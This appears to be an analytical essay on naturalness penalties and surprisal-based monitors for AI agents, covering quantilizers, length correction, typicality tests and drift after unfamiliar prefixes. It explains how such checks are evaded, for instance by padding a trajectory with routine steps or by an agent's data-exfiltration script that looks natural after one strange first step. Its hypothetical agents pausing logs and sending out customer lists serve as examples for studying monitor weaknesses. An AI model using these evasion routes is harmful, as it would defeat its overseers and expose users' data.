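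The problem is harder when hundreds of steps separate the parts. Suppose a reference agent has the chance to create a guest account, then pause the activity log, then export the customer list during a long task. It does each of these in one run out of ten. The first two are independent, so it does both in one run out of 100. But it does all three in only one run in a million, so after creating the account and pausing the log, it exports the list one time in 10,000.

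A scorer with the full prefix assigns the three actions surprisals of 2.3, 2.3 and 9.2 nats. The export's probability is therefore about 0.0001, which fails a floor of 0.01. If the scorer's context has lost the first two actions, it gives the export its usual probability of 0.1, and the export passes. The total surprisal falls from 13.8 nats to 6.9, as though the combination occurred once in 1,000 runs instead of once in a million.

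Calculating KL divergence with the same short context doesn't solve the problem. A policy could take all three actions in one run out of ten and none in the others. It would take each action exactly as often as the reference does, so its divergence would be zero under a scorer without memory. With the full prefix, the divergence would be about 1.3 nats if the reference exports at the same rate after every other history.

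A longer context repairs this failure, provided the reference model has learned how distant steps relate. It doesn't help with a 55% lean between equal options, because each choice really is ordinary given everything that came before. With the numbers from these examples, the measures compare as follows:

| Trajectory or policy | Floor of 0.01 on each step | Total surprisal | Total KL divergence | Randomness deficiency |
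|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% lean over 1,000 even choices | Passes | 693 nats, the same as the reference | 5 nats | About 3 bits, or 66 over 10,000 choices |
| 1,000 heads | Passes | 693 nats, the same as any other run | 693 nats for a policy that always does this | About 990 bits |
| Account, log and export in one run | Passes with a short context, fails with the full prefix | 6.9 nats with a short context, 13.8 with the full prefix | 0 with a short context, 1.3 nats with the full prefix | Up to about 20 bits |

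### A hundred 99th-percentile actions

Quantilizers are systems that sample from the best-scoring fraction of the reference's outputs. People discussing them on forums have noted that taking 100 actions in a row, each at the 99th percentile of human actions, is different from choosing one policy at the 99th percentile.

A quantilizer that samples complete trajectories from the top 1% makes each one at most 100 times as probable as it was under the reference, for a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. MIRI explains in its summary of Taylor's work that the expected harm is then at most 100 times that of relying on the reference. If the system instead samples from the top 1% at each of 100 steps, the factors multiply, so a trajectory can become 10²⁰⁰ times as probable and the divergence rises to 460 nats. The limit on expected harm is then 10²⁰⁰ times that of the reference, which offers no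 protection.

The two procedures also produce very different behaviour. Suppose a trajectory's score is the sum of 100 independent contributions, each with the same normal distribution. A 99th-percentile trajectory scores 2.33 standard deviations above average, which it can reach with contributions that are each only 0.233 standard deviations above average, or at about the 59th percentile. A chain of 99th-percentile actions scores 23 standard deviations above average, which the reference would match about once in 10¹¹⁹ attempts.

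Language models provide a practical parallel in best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that its KL divergence from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. The best of 16 complete responses therefore costs at most 1.84 nats. Some systems choose repeatedly during a response, keeping the best of several short continuations before generating the next block. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports approximate upper limits for a method that does this every 16 tokens:

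| Continuations compared per block | Limit on KL for the whole response | Limit for one choice among as many complete responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 nats | 0.19 nats |
| 4 | 9.4 nats | 0.64 nats |
| 8 | 18.1 nats | 1.20 nats |
| 16 | 27.7 nats | 1.84 nats |

In every row, the limit for the whole response is about 15 times the limit for a single choice, as expected from the chain rule for about 15 blocks. Choosing once among complete responses would take around three trillion samples to reach a limit of 27.7 nats. These are upper limits, and the true divergence can be much lower when the reference has few options. With two equally likely options, keeping the better of two samples gives a divergence of 0.13 nats, compared with the limit of 0.19, and the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats however many samples are drawn.

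Whether the remark requires the steps to be independent depends on how one defines the percentiles. If each percentile is relative to what the reference would do after the current prefix, landing in the top 1% adds 4.6 nats at every step, however strongly the steps depend on each other. This requires only that the reference still varies enough to have a top 1%.

If each percentile is relative to everyone who has faced a similar step, regardless of what they did before, the rarity of the whole chain depends heavily on whether people's ranks at different steps are independent. If they are, one person in 10²⁰⁰ would be in the top 1% at all 100 steps. But if skill carries over completely, the same people are in the top 1% every time, so one person in 100 would manage it and the chain is no different from a 99th-percentile policy. Human behaviour on most tasks probably lies between these extremes.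 Such a chain can also be rarer than independence implies if good choices conflict, as when the best action at each step would use up the same budget.

The consequences for safety depend on how harm is assumed to arise. Suppose earlier choices don't affect later steps, and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step. Choosing from the top 1% then makes the expected harm of each step at most 100 times as large, so the expected total is also at most 100 times as large, even after 100 steps. If harm instead occurs only when all 100 actions are in the top 1%, the chained policy would cause it in every run, while the reference, with independent steps, would cause it once in 10²⁰⁰ runs.

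## The typical set and length normalization

The examples so far compared trajectories with the same number of steps. Real outputs vary in length, and total surprisal rises with length because no step has a probability above 1. If ordinary tokens average 2 nats, an ordinary ten-token sentence scores about 20 nats and an ordinary page of 500 tokens about 1,000. A ceiling of 100 nats would reject the page and accept five tokens of gibberish at 12 nats each.

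### The empty translation

Machine translation provided an example of this bias. A translation program looks for the output its model considers most probable, usually with beam search, which keeps a few promising partial translations at each step and can miss the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, described a search that always finds the most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could drop any partial translation already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

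They ran the exact search on 2,169 English sentences, translating them into German. For 51.8% of them, the model's most probable translation was empty, containing only the end marker. This was true of almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. Ordinary beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the exact search scored 2.1. The program had produced good translations only because beam search failed to find the most probable ones.

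For example, suppose a translation model gives a probability of about one in 22,000 (10 nats) to stopping immediately. A good 20-token translation that averages 0.6 nats per token has a total surprisal of 12 nats, so it is only about one seventh as probable as the empty one. Sampling from the model, instead of searching for the most probable output, would still almost never return an empty translation, because nearly all the probability belongs to non-empty ones. It is spread over so many of them that no single one has much.

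Banning empty outputs didn't remove the bias toward short ones. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many came out only slightly longer than that. A naturalness penalty based on total surprisal would also favor short trajectories, so an agent could lower its penalty by abandoning the task early.

### The typical set

The empty translation shows that an output can be the most probable one without being ordinary. Information theorists describe ordinary outputs using the typical set. Suppose a source draws every token independently from the same distribution ρ, which has entropy H. The typical set contains the sequences of n tokens whose average surprisal is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

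| −(1/n) log ρ(y₁ … yₙ) − H | ≤ ε

According to the asymptotic equipartition property, the probability that the source produces a sequence in the typical set approaches 1 as n grows, however small the margin. This follows from the law of large numbers, because H is the expected surprisal of one token and the average surprisal over many independent tokens tends towards H. "Equipartition" refers to the typical sequences having roughly equal probabilities. Each has a probability of roughly e⁻ⁿᴴ, with H in nats, so there are roughly eⁿᴴ of them.

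The most probable sequence is usually not in the typical set. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) illustrates this with a two-token model that repeats the previous token with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, so its entropy is 0.47 bits per step. The most probable string never switches and averages 0.15 bits of surprisal per step, while the least probable switches every time and averages 3.3. Typical strings switch at about one step in ten.

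Over 1,000 steps, the string with no switches has a probability of roughly one in 10⁴⁶. Each string with 100 switches is about 10⁹⁵ times less probable, but there are around 10¹⁴⁰ such strings, and together they make up 4% of the model's output. Strings with 70 to 130 switches make up nearly all of the output.

A penalty that always decreases as surprisal falls would push a policy towards the string that never switches, which the reference would practically never produce. Taylor's cold, crystalline burrito has the same fault. A naturalness test based on surprisal therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. Even with both, it can't distinguish between equally probable sequences, such as the purchasing policy's orders and an honest buyer's.

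### Equipartition in language models

In real text, each token depends on the ones before it, and some passages are much more predictable than others. There may be no single entropy per token for the average to settle near. Mudireddy and colleagues prove a version of the property that doesn't need one. Let Hₜ be the entropy of the model's distribution for token t, given the text that actually came before it. For long texts that the model generates, the difference

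−(1/n) log ρ(y₁ … yₙ) − (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ)/n

approaches zero in probability. The first term is the average surprisal of the text, and the second is the average entropy of the distributions from which its tokens came.

For any prefix, the expected surprisal of the next token is Hₜ, so the difference between the token's surprisal and Hₜ averages zero whatever came before. The differences at separate steps are therefore uncorrelated, even if the tokens depend strongly on each other, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If surprisal per token has a maximum, as it does when the model never chooses tokens with a probability below, say, 10⁻¹⁰, the standard deviation of the sum grows no faster than √n. The standard deviation of the average difference then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

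The result suggests scoring a text by its total surprisal minus its total entropy, divided by the square root of the summed variances. This z-score is how many standard deviations more or less surprising the text is than the model's own output would be. Mudireddy and colleagues argue that at most one text in nine should be more than three standard deviations out. They treat the tokens as independent draws from the distributions along the text, so the bound isn't exact. For example, a model could become completely predictable whenever its score passed some threshold, and the score would then stay there until the end.

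They tested the theory on two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, generating texts of up to 10,240 tokens and choosing each token from the 100 most probable. The average surprisal of these texts was consistently within two standard deviations of the average entropy. They then used Llama to score an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro. Both had an average surprisal several standard deviations above the average entropy.

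Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations too predictable. Llama's average entropy on the *Alice* excerpt was only 0.11 bits per token, and Mudireddy and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized it. Even so, Llama probably would not reproduce a long excerpt by sampling. With a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would make its first error after about 100 tokens on average.

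These results are encouraging for recognizing Llama's output, but less so for testing naturalness with Llama as the model of human writing. Such a test would reject the magazine article as too surprising and the novels as too predictable. Part of the article's excess surprisal may come from the method. The entropy covered only about 100 tokens per step, but the surprisal included the actual next token even when it was not among the 100 most probable, which makes outside text look more surprising.

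Bad text can also pass a z-score test. Mudireddy and colleagues note that very long generated texts can be repetitive and ungrammatical and still satisfy the equipartition property. Once a text starts to loop, further repetition becomes the most probable continuation, so the entropy falls along with the surprisal. Comparing the surprisal with a fixed entropy taken from ordinary writing would detect the loop, but it would also penalize a legal form for being predictable.

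### What an average hides

Suppose a trajectory has 2,000 steps whose surprisals are independent under the reference, each with a mean of 2 nats and a standard deviation of 2 nats. The total surprisal then has a mean of 4,000 nats and a standard deviation of 2 × √2,000, or about 89 nats.

If five steps score 12 nats instead of 2, the total rises by 50 nats, or 0.56 standard deviations, which ordinary variation would hide. If every step scores 0.2 nats more than usual, the total rises by 400 nats, or 4.5 standard deviations, and any reasonable test would flag the trajectory. But a slight excess at every step could come from a technical subject or an unfamiliar dialect, while the five high-scoring steps might be where an agent copies a password and sends it to a stranger.

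The dilution gets worse with length. The same five steps would raise the total by 5.6 standard deviations in a trajectory of 20 steps, but by only 0.06 in one of 200,000. Someone could hide a few strange actions from this test by adding a long stretch of routine work.

Whether five steps at 12 nats are suspicious in themselves depends on how often such steps occur under the reference, which can't be determined from the mean and standard deviation alone. If surprisals followed an exponential distribution, which has equal mean and standard deviation, about five steps in 2,000 would exceed 12 nats. If steps reached 12 nats only once in a million under the reference, five in one trajectory would be almost impossible by chance. A test that counts very surprising steps can use this information, which is lost in averaging.

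Scoring short windows of the trajectory also helps, mainly when the strange steps are close together. Five consecutive steps at 12 nats are 11 standard deviations above the usual total for five steps. Even if surprisals are exponentially distributed, fewer than one ordinary trajectory in 100,000 would contain a window that extreme.

### Ways of correcting for length

The simplest correction is to divide a sequence's log-probability by its number of tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne tried this on the roughly half of their sentences for which the slower search was practical. Without the correction, exact search produced translations 74% as long as the human ones, with a BLEU score of 27.2. With it, the translations were 103% as long and scored 36.4. Beam search without any correction scored slightly higher, at 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that dividing by length corrects the length of the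 translations but not the model's underlying error.

Dividing summed log-probability by length can also replace a bias towards short outputs with one towards long outputs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, found this in systems that recommend products by generating a title from a catalogue one token at a time. After the first few words of a long title, the catalogue often allows only one or two continuations, so the remaining tokens are almost certain. These "ghost tokens", a term from the earlier method D3, add almost nothing to the total surprisal but count fully towards the length.

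For example, suppose one title has two tokens with surprisals of 1.5 nats each, and another has two tokens at 2.5 nats each, followed by eight that are practically certain. The second title is about seven times less probable, because its total surprisal is about 5 nats rather than 3, but its mean surprisal per token is lower, at about 0.5 nats rather than 1.5.

Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the token count with a sum in which each step contributes log₂ of its number of permitted continuations. A step with eight options counts as 3 and a step with one option counts as zero. They also weighted each token's log-probability by the same quantity. Removing this correction from their system cut ranking accuracy by 26% to 45% on three Amazon datasets. The method requires a list of permitted outputs, which open-ended text doesn't have, but the entropy at each step can be used in a similar way.

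Averages also favour long outputs because tokens tend to become more predictable as a text goes on. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, measured this trend over whole responses and within sentences. Their correction multiplies each token's probability by a factor that shrinks with its distance from the start of the response and from the end of the previous sentence. This increases the token's surprisal by an amount that grows with both distances. They also cap the score so that very probable tokens don't dominate it. When they used log-probability to separate good answers from bad, raising the threshold helped at first, but a threshold above −1 rejected many correct answers. They therefore use probability to exclude very poor answers and don't try to maximize it.

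Another correction keeps the total log-likelihood but subtracts the amount expected for the sequence's length, estimated with a fitted slope. Truong and Bepler (2025) did this for proteins, which are chains of amino acids that a model can treat as tokens, in *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model*. They wanted to predict the effects of insertions and deletions, which change a protein's length. In a sample of protein families, log-likelihood fell by about 1.96 for each extra amino acid, so they added 1.96 times the length to every score.

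The best slope depended on the task. For laboratory measurements of mutated proteins, it was 2.1, and 1.96 worked almost as well. For predicting which mutations cause disease, it was between 0.9 and 1.2, and using 1.96 made the predictions slightly worse. Length explained about 75% of the variance in log-likelihood, and much of the rest may depend on the protein family.

*Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to reason, and measures a model's confidence in an answer by averaging over only the most uncertain 20% or so of its tokens. The other positions are more predictable. The most probable token there often has a probability above 0.9, and including these positions would weaken the signal. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 43.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.6% using a standard method, but this comparison tested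 the whole training method, not just the averaging rule.

How such a rule selects tokens matters for a naturalness test. The paper describes the selected tokens both as positions of high uncertainty and as low-probability tokens. If the reference assigns a 99.9% probability to an agent answering "no" to a request for a password and the agent answers "yes", selecting by uncertainty would ignore that step, while selecting by low probability would include it.

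To see how the corrections respond to padding, suppose a trajectory has 20 steps. Fifteen score 2 nats and five score 12, while the reference averages 2 nats with a standard deviation of 2. The agent then adds 25 steps that are almost certain given what came before, such as the remaining lines of a standard form.

| Score | Before padding | After padding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 90 nats | 90 nats | Favours short outputs |
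| Mean surprisal | 4.5 nats | 2 nats | Near-certain steps dilute it |
| Total minus 2 nats per step | 50 nats | 0 nats | Near-certain steps earn credit, and the right slope varies |
| Entropy-based z-score | 5.6 | 5.6 | Many ordinary, uncertain steps dilute it |
| Mean over the uncertain steps | 4.5 nats | 4.5 nats | Can omit a strange choice where the reference was almost certain |

After padding, the mean and the slope-corrected total are exactly what the reference would produce, so a lower limit wouldn't catch the trajectory either. The z-score doesn't change, because a near-certain step adds almost nothing to the expected surprisal or its variance. This makes it the best single score for comparing outputs of different lengths, but it requires the reference's full distribution at every step. It should also be combined with a check on individual steps, because 2,000 uncertain steps would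 still hide the five strange ones.

### The typicality test and its critics

Research on images produced a formal test based on the typical set. An image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to its training data, yet its samples never looked like house numbers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the house numbers were in a region of high density but outside the typical set. They compared this to a d-dimensional normal distribution with unit variance, where density is highest at the centre but nearly all samples lie about √d from it.

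Their test takes a batch of M inputs and calculates

| average of −log p(x) over the batch − H |

where p is the model's likelihood and H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of size M from ordinary data that the model has not trained on and find the value that 99% of them stay below. The absolute value makes the test two-sided, so it flags inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as too low.

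For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, but only 1% of ordinary batches. Nalisnick and colleagues also reported failures. Under one model trained on images of clothing, letters of the alphabet had almost the same spread of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged just 1% of the batches of letters, even with 25 images in each. Under a model trained on faces, CIFAR-10 photographs scored as more typical than new photographs of faces.

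Someone checking an agent often has only one trajectory, not a batch. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that the typical set of a general distribution does not guarantee that a single sample's surprisal will be close to the expected value. Suppose a model writes forms half the time, at 0.5 nats per token, and poems the other half, at 3 nats per token. The average is 1.75 nats, which none of its texts comes near. A threshold wide enough to accept both kinds would also accept anything in between. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) makes the related point that training only to minimize average surprisal does not account for how widely surprisal varies, so the resulting model can be a poor basis for testing single inputs.

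Mudireddy and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem of forms and poems for language models by comparing each text with the entropy along its own path. It doesn't help with an outlier that Wang and colleagues constructed by repeating two random numbers forever. They chose the numbers so that the average of their squares was exactly the value needed to pass the typicality test, and only a test for correlations between positions could detect the repetition.

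Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute the typical-set explanation and attribute the high likelihoods of out-of-distribution images to errors in the models' estimates. They also prove that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about what kinds of outliers matter. For example, if a test accepts 99% of ordinary data, a source that produces only the accepted 99% has a different distribution from the ordinary data, but the test will never flag it.

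The evidence on model error is mixed. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues reproduced the failures with a normal distribution fitted to image pixels. When they used it to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, a one-sided likelihood test ranked a random house number as more unusual than a random photograph only 2% of the time. A two-sided test raised this to 76%, and their correlation test raised it to 95%. They argue that a likelihood test can fail even when the model contains the information needed to tell the images apart. This weakens the case for blaming deep networks in particular, but it doesn't rule out model error, because a normal distribution is also a poor model of photographs.

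Both explanations have clear examples in sequences. The two-token model gives the exact distribution of its own output, yet its most probable string is still atypical. The empty translations reflect an error in the model, because human translators don't leave half of all sentences untranslated. A two-sided test is necessary even when the reference is perfect, but it doesn't correct the errors in an imperfect reference.

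*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defends typicality on practical grounds, reporting that a related score does better than other methods on several image benchmarks. The score measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes when the input changes slightly, so it doesn't transfer directly to text, where tokens are discrete.

Le Lan and Dinh raised a different objection, which *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) summarizes. Likelihood scores can be unreliable even with a perfect model, because they depend on how the data are represented. Switching a continuous quantity such as brightness to a logarithmic scale, for example, stretches some regions and compresses others. This changes the density at each point and can reverse which of two images has the higher likelihood.

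This objection applies only partly to text. Tokens are discrete, so re-encoding every text reversibly does not change the probability of a complete text or its total surprisal. But the choice of tokenizer can still change the mean surprisal. It can also change the entropy-based z-score, because the division into steps determines which distributions contribute to the expected surprisal.

In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend likelihood ratios, which compare a model's probability for an input with that of an alternative model. The alternative supplies the missing assumption about which outliers matter. Wang and colleagues used a general-purpose image compressor as the alternative. Their ratio separated house numbers from photographs of faces almost perfectly, but did worse than chance at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from those in a larger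 and more varied collection.

During training, the policy can serve as the alternative, which gives the log-ratio used in KL divergence. This avoids much of the trouble with length, because steps where the two models agree add nothing to the total, however many there are. An auditor without the policy's probabilities must choose another alternative, and can miss departures that this alternative doesn't represent.

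## Naturalness after an unnatural beginning

A policy and its reference can also agree because something strange has already happened and both would continue it. Suppose an agent asked to tidy a spreadsheet instead starts writing a script that sends the customer list to an outside server. The reference would start such a script about once in 22,000 runs, so this step has a surprisal of 10 nats. After that, the script is easy to predict, and the remaining 999 steps average 0.01 nats each.

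Every line of the script is natural given the lines before it, but the whole run is a very unnatural way to tidy a spreadsheet. By the chain rule, the run's total surprisal includes the surprisal of the strange first step. A penalty on a later step depends only on that step's surprisal given its prefix, which measures conditional naturalness. A later step can therefore score well because the prefix is strange.

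### One charge for a strange turn

For comparison, suppose another run produces an ordinary 1,000-step report on the spreadsheet. Its surprisals average 2 nats and follow an exponential distribution.

| Score | Ordinary report | Script that sends the customer list |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum surprisal | About 15 nats | 10 nats |
| Mean surprisal | 2 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Total surprisal | 2,000 nats | 20 nats |

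The script scores lower than the report on all three measures. A maximum of 9 nats per step would block the script, but it would also block almost every ordinary report, because a typical report has about 11 steps above that level. A minimum mean would block the script too, along with harmless predictable text such as a copied form.

KL divergence handles the report better, because it is zero for a policy that writes reports just as the reference does. A policy that always starts the script, and then continues as the reference would, has a divergence of 10 nats, all from the first step. The divergence is the same whether the script sends one customer's details or a million. The arithmetic is correct, because the policy has only made these runs 22,000 times as common. But the divergence reflects how unlikely the first step was under the reference, and the harm may all come later.

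An unnatural beginning may not add to the KL divergence between the policy and the reference if it comes from the environment, for example in a web page or another agent's message. The environment's probabilities cancel in the divergence, so only the policy's response counts, and that response may be quite ordinary for the reference.

The typicality test has the same weakness, because Mudireddy and colleagues compare a text's surprisal with the average entropy along the text's own path, which varies between texts. In their informal proof, they compare each text with the output of an imagined auxiliary model that draws every token independently from the distributions along that text. The standard for judging a strange text therefore comes from the text itself. For the script, the auxiliary model writes scripts for sending out customer lists.

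If the reference had an entropy of 2 nats at the first step and 0.01 nats at each later one, the script's surprisal would exceed the reference's entropy by 8 nats in total, or 0.008 nats per step. Suppose each later step is a choice between a nearly certain token and an alternative with a probability of about one in 760, which gives an entropy of 0.01 nats. The standard deviation of surprisal over the whole run is then about 8 nats, so the script is only about one standard deviation above the expected value. A longer script with the same 8-nat excess would be less than one standard deviation above it.

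### Whether models return to normal

These figures assume that the reference would continue the script. If it would usually stop and go back to the spreadsheet, each further line would be improbable and would add to a per-step penalty. Experiments have found both behaviours.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller ones, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

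To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to the models producing the most likely continuation of their context, since a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

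A smaller experiment isolates the effect of a single error. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the model Qwen3-8B keep a ledger in which each line began with a counter. Without intervention, the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one line around step 100 so that its counter was 10 too high. Between 16 and 20 steps later, the counter was still 10 too high in all 20 runs. Each of these later counters was one more than the counter before it, so a scorer that checked only whether a line followed from the previous one would find no error in these lines.

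Models that reason before answering are more likely to recover. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, versions of Qwen3 trained to think first had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had shifted these models towards solving the task and away from continuing the context. It may also have helped that their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context.

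von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interfered with the reasoning itself. They took correct solutions by nine open models and altered them at one of five points, for example by adding a false mathematical fact, a wrong step or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. The models then continued from there. They nearly always reached the right answer, although early changes did more damage, and irrelevant or misleading insertions could make the reasoning more than three times as long. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait". Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, even though the content stayed the same.

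They used problems that every model could already solve, and most of their changes affected a single step. Models do worse when the prefix comes from a real failure. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, cut each one at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the attempts it plots, continuations from early cuts were often correct, but the success rate dropped sharply at later cuts and stayed low. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) measured the same kind of decline on 131 questions that all of its models could sometimes answer. Training a model to continue from failed prefixes made it better at recovering.

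Agents can also get stuck in odd behaviour during long runs. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that capable models make a profit in most runs, but that every model has some runs in which it falls into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovers. These breakdowns have no clear connection with how full the model's context is.

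Researchers were debating this problem before language-model agents existed. A language model learns to predict the next word of human text, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and many researchers expected it to distort a text more as the text got longer. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found some loss of quality that did not grow with the length of the prefix, and concluded that the models of the time could partly correct themselves.

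In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described how ChatGPT and GPT-4 would give a wrong answer and then support it with false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Asserting a claim it can recognize as false is unnatural for a model in isolation, but becomes natural once the model has an answer to justify.

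A naturalness penalty depends heavily on which model supplies the probabilities. A reasoning model might interrupt the script with a "wait", which would make continuing the script less probable and increase the penalty for it. A base model that has only learned to predict text is less likely to interrupt.

### Compounding error

Even without self-conditioning, small errors add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. Sinha and colleagues turn this around to find the length at which the chance of success falls to s:

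H = ln s / ln p

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to 693 steps.

A result from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, is more pessimistic. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered. A mistake may lead to a situation the expert never encountered, and the learner may then do badly for the rest of the task. With H steps and an error rate of ε in familiar situations, the expected number of bad steps can reach about εH²/2. For an error rate of one in 10,000, this maximum is about 0.5 in a 100-step task and 50 in a 1,000-step task. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected numbers would be 0.01 and 0.1.

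Ross and Bagnell published the quadratic bound in 2010. In Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, it takes the form

expert's expected reward − learner's expected reward ≲ R × H × L

where L is the learner's average error rate per step in situations the expert visits, R is the largest possible total reward, and the symbol ≲ ignores constant factors. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the loss grows with H². Ross and Bagnell also showed that this bound is tight, using an environment with only three states.

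The usual remedy has been to collect expert advice in the situations the learner gets into. In the DAgger algorithm, the learner acts, the expert says what it should have done at each point, and the learner trains on the corrections. This reduces the growth from quadratic to linear if mistakes are recoverable, meaning that there is a limit, independent of H, on how much an expert would lose by making one wrong move and then acting normally.

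Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning can often do as well without the extra advice. Instead of counting wrong actions, they train with the logarithmic loss, which is the total surprisal of the expert's actions under the learner. Their analysis then limits how far the learner can differ from the expert over whole trajectories. If the learner goes wrong at any point in only 1% of its runs, it loses at most 1% of R, however early the mistakes occur and however badly it behaves afterwards. With n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies, the bounds compare as follows:

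| Analysis | Bound on the loss | If each step can earn up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting wrong actions | R × H × log\|Π\| / n | H² × log\|Π\| / n |
| Logarithmic loss | R × log\|Π\| / n | H × log\|Π\| / n |

In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's loss did not grow with task length when the researchers held the total reward fixed. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

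The better bound holds only if the set of candidate policies includes the expert's and the learner uses the same rule at every step. If it must learn a separate rule for each step, the extra factor of H returns. The table also assumes an expert who always acts the same way in a given situation. For experts who act randomly, as human writers in effect do, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, though a condition similar to recoverability can reduce it to linear.

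This helps with building a reference from human behaviour, since a well-fitted imitator needn't drift further from its source with every step. But it doesn't settle what happens after the spreadsheet agent starts its script. The bounds limit how often an imitator goes wrong when it acts for itself, but not what it does afterwards. Here the prefix comes from a different policy, trained to earn reward, which can easily produce prefixes that the imitator would almost never write.

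### Reference probabilities after an unfamiliar prefix

A reference model assigns a probability to any next step after any prefix, but training only constrains those probabilities after prefixes similar to those in its data. Two models could have nearly the same average loss on ordinary human text and still assign completely different probabilities to what follows a prefix that appears once in a million documents.

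In robotics, the resulting errors can be severe. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) fitted neural networks to demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. For each situation, the network gave a normal distribution over actions, with standard deviation σ. In situations unlike those in the demonstrations, σ shrank to almost zero, when it should have grown to reflect greater uncertainty.

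The KL divergence of a policy from such a reference includes the term (difference in means)² / 2σ². If the means differ by one unit, this term is 0.5 nats when σ is 1 and 5,000 nats when σ is 0.01. The penalty therefore forced the robot towards actions that were essentially arbitrary. Setting a minimum for σ would limit the penalty, but the penalty would still pull the policy towards bad predictions. Rudner and colleagues had more success with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data.

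The script has the opposite problem, a penalty that is too weak after the strange step. Neither error can be detected from the penalty alone, because an unsupported probability looks the same as a well-supported one.

Evidence for language models comes mostly from on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes text and a larger "teacher" model scores each token. The teacher acts as a reference and must score prefixes that it wouldn't have written. *O²PD* (2026) tested a teacher that solved 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems alone, while its student solved 73.8%. When the teacher had to finish solutions that the student had begun, its success rate fell as the student's part got longer. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found a marked decline when the student was heading toward a wrong answer. These experiments measured how well the teacher could solve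 problems, not whether its probabilities were accurate. Part of the decline may occur because bad solutions are hard to rescue, as they would be for people.

In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) expect that after such a start, a teacher will assign some probability to continuing the mistaken argument and some to words like "wait" and "actually" that begin a correction. If the split is even, a policy that always continues incurs a penalty of 0.69 nats at that point. They also note that in a repetitive loop the teacher's probabilities match the student's, so the penalty disappears.

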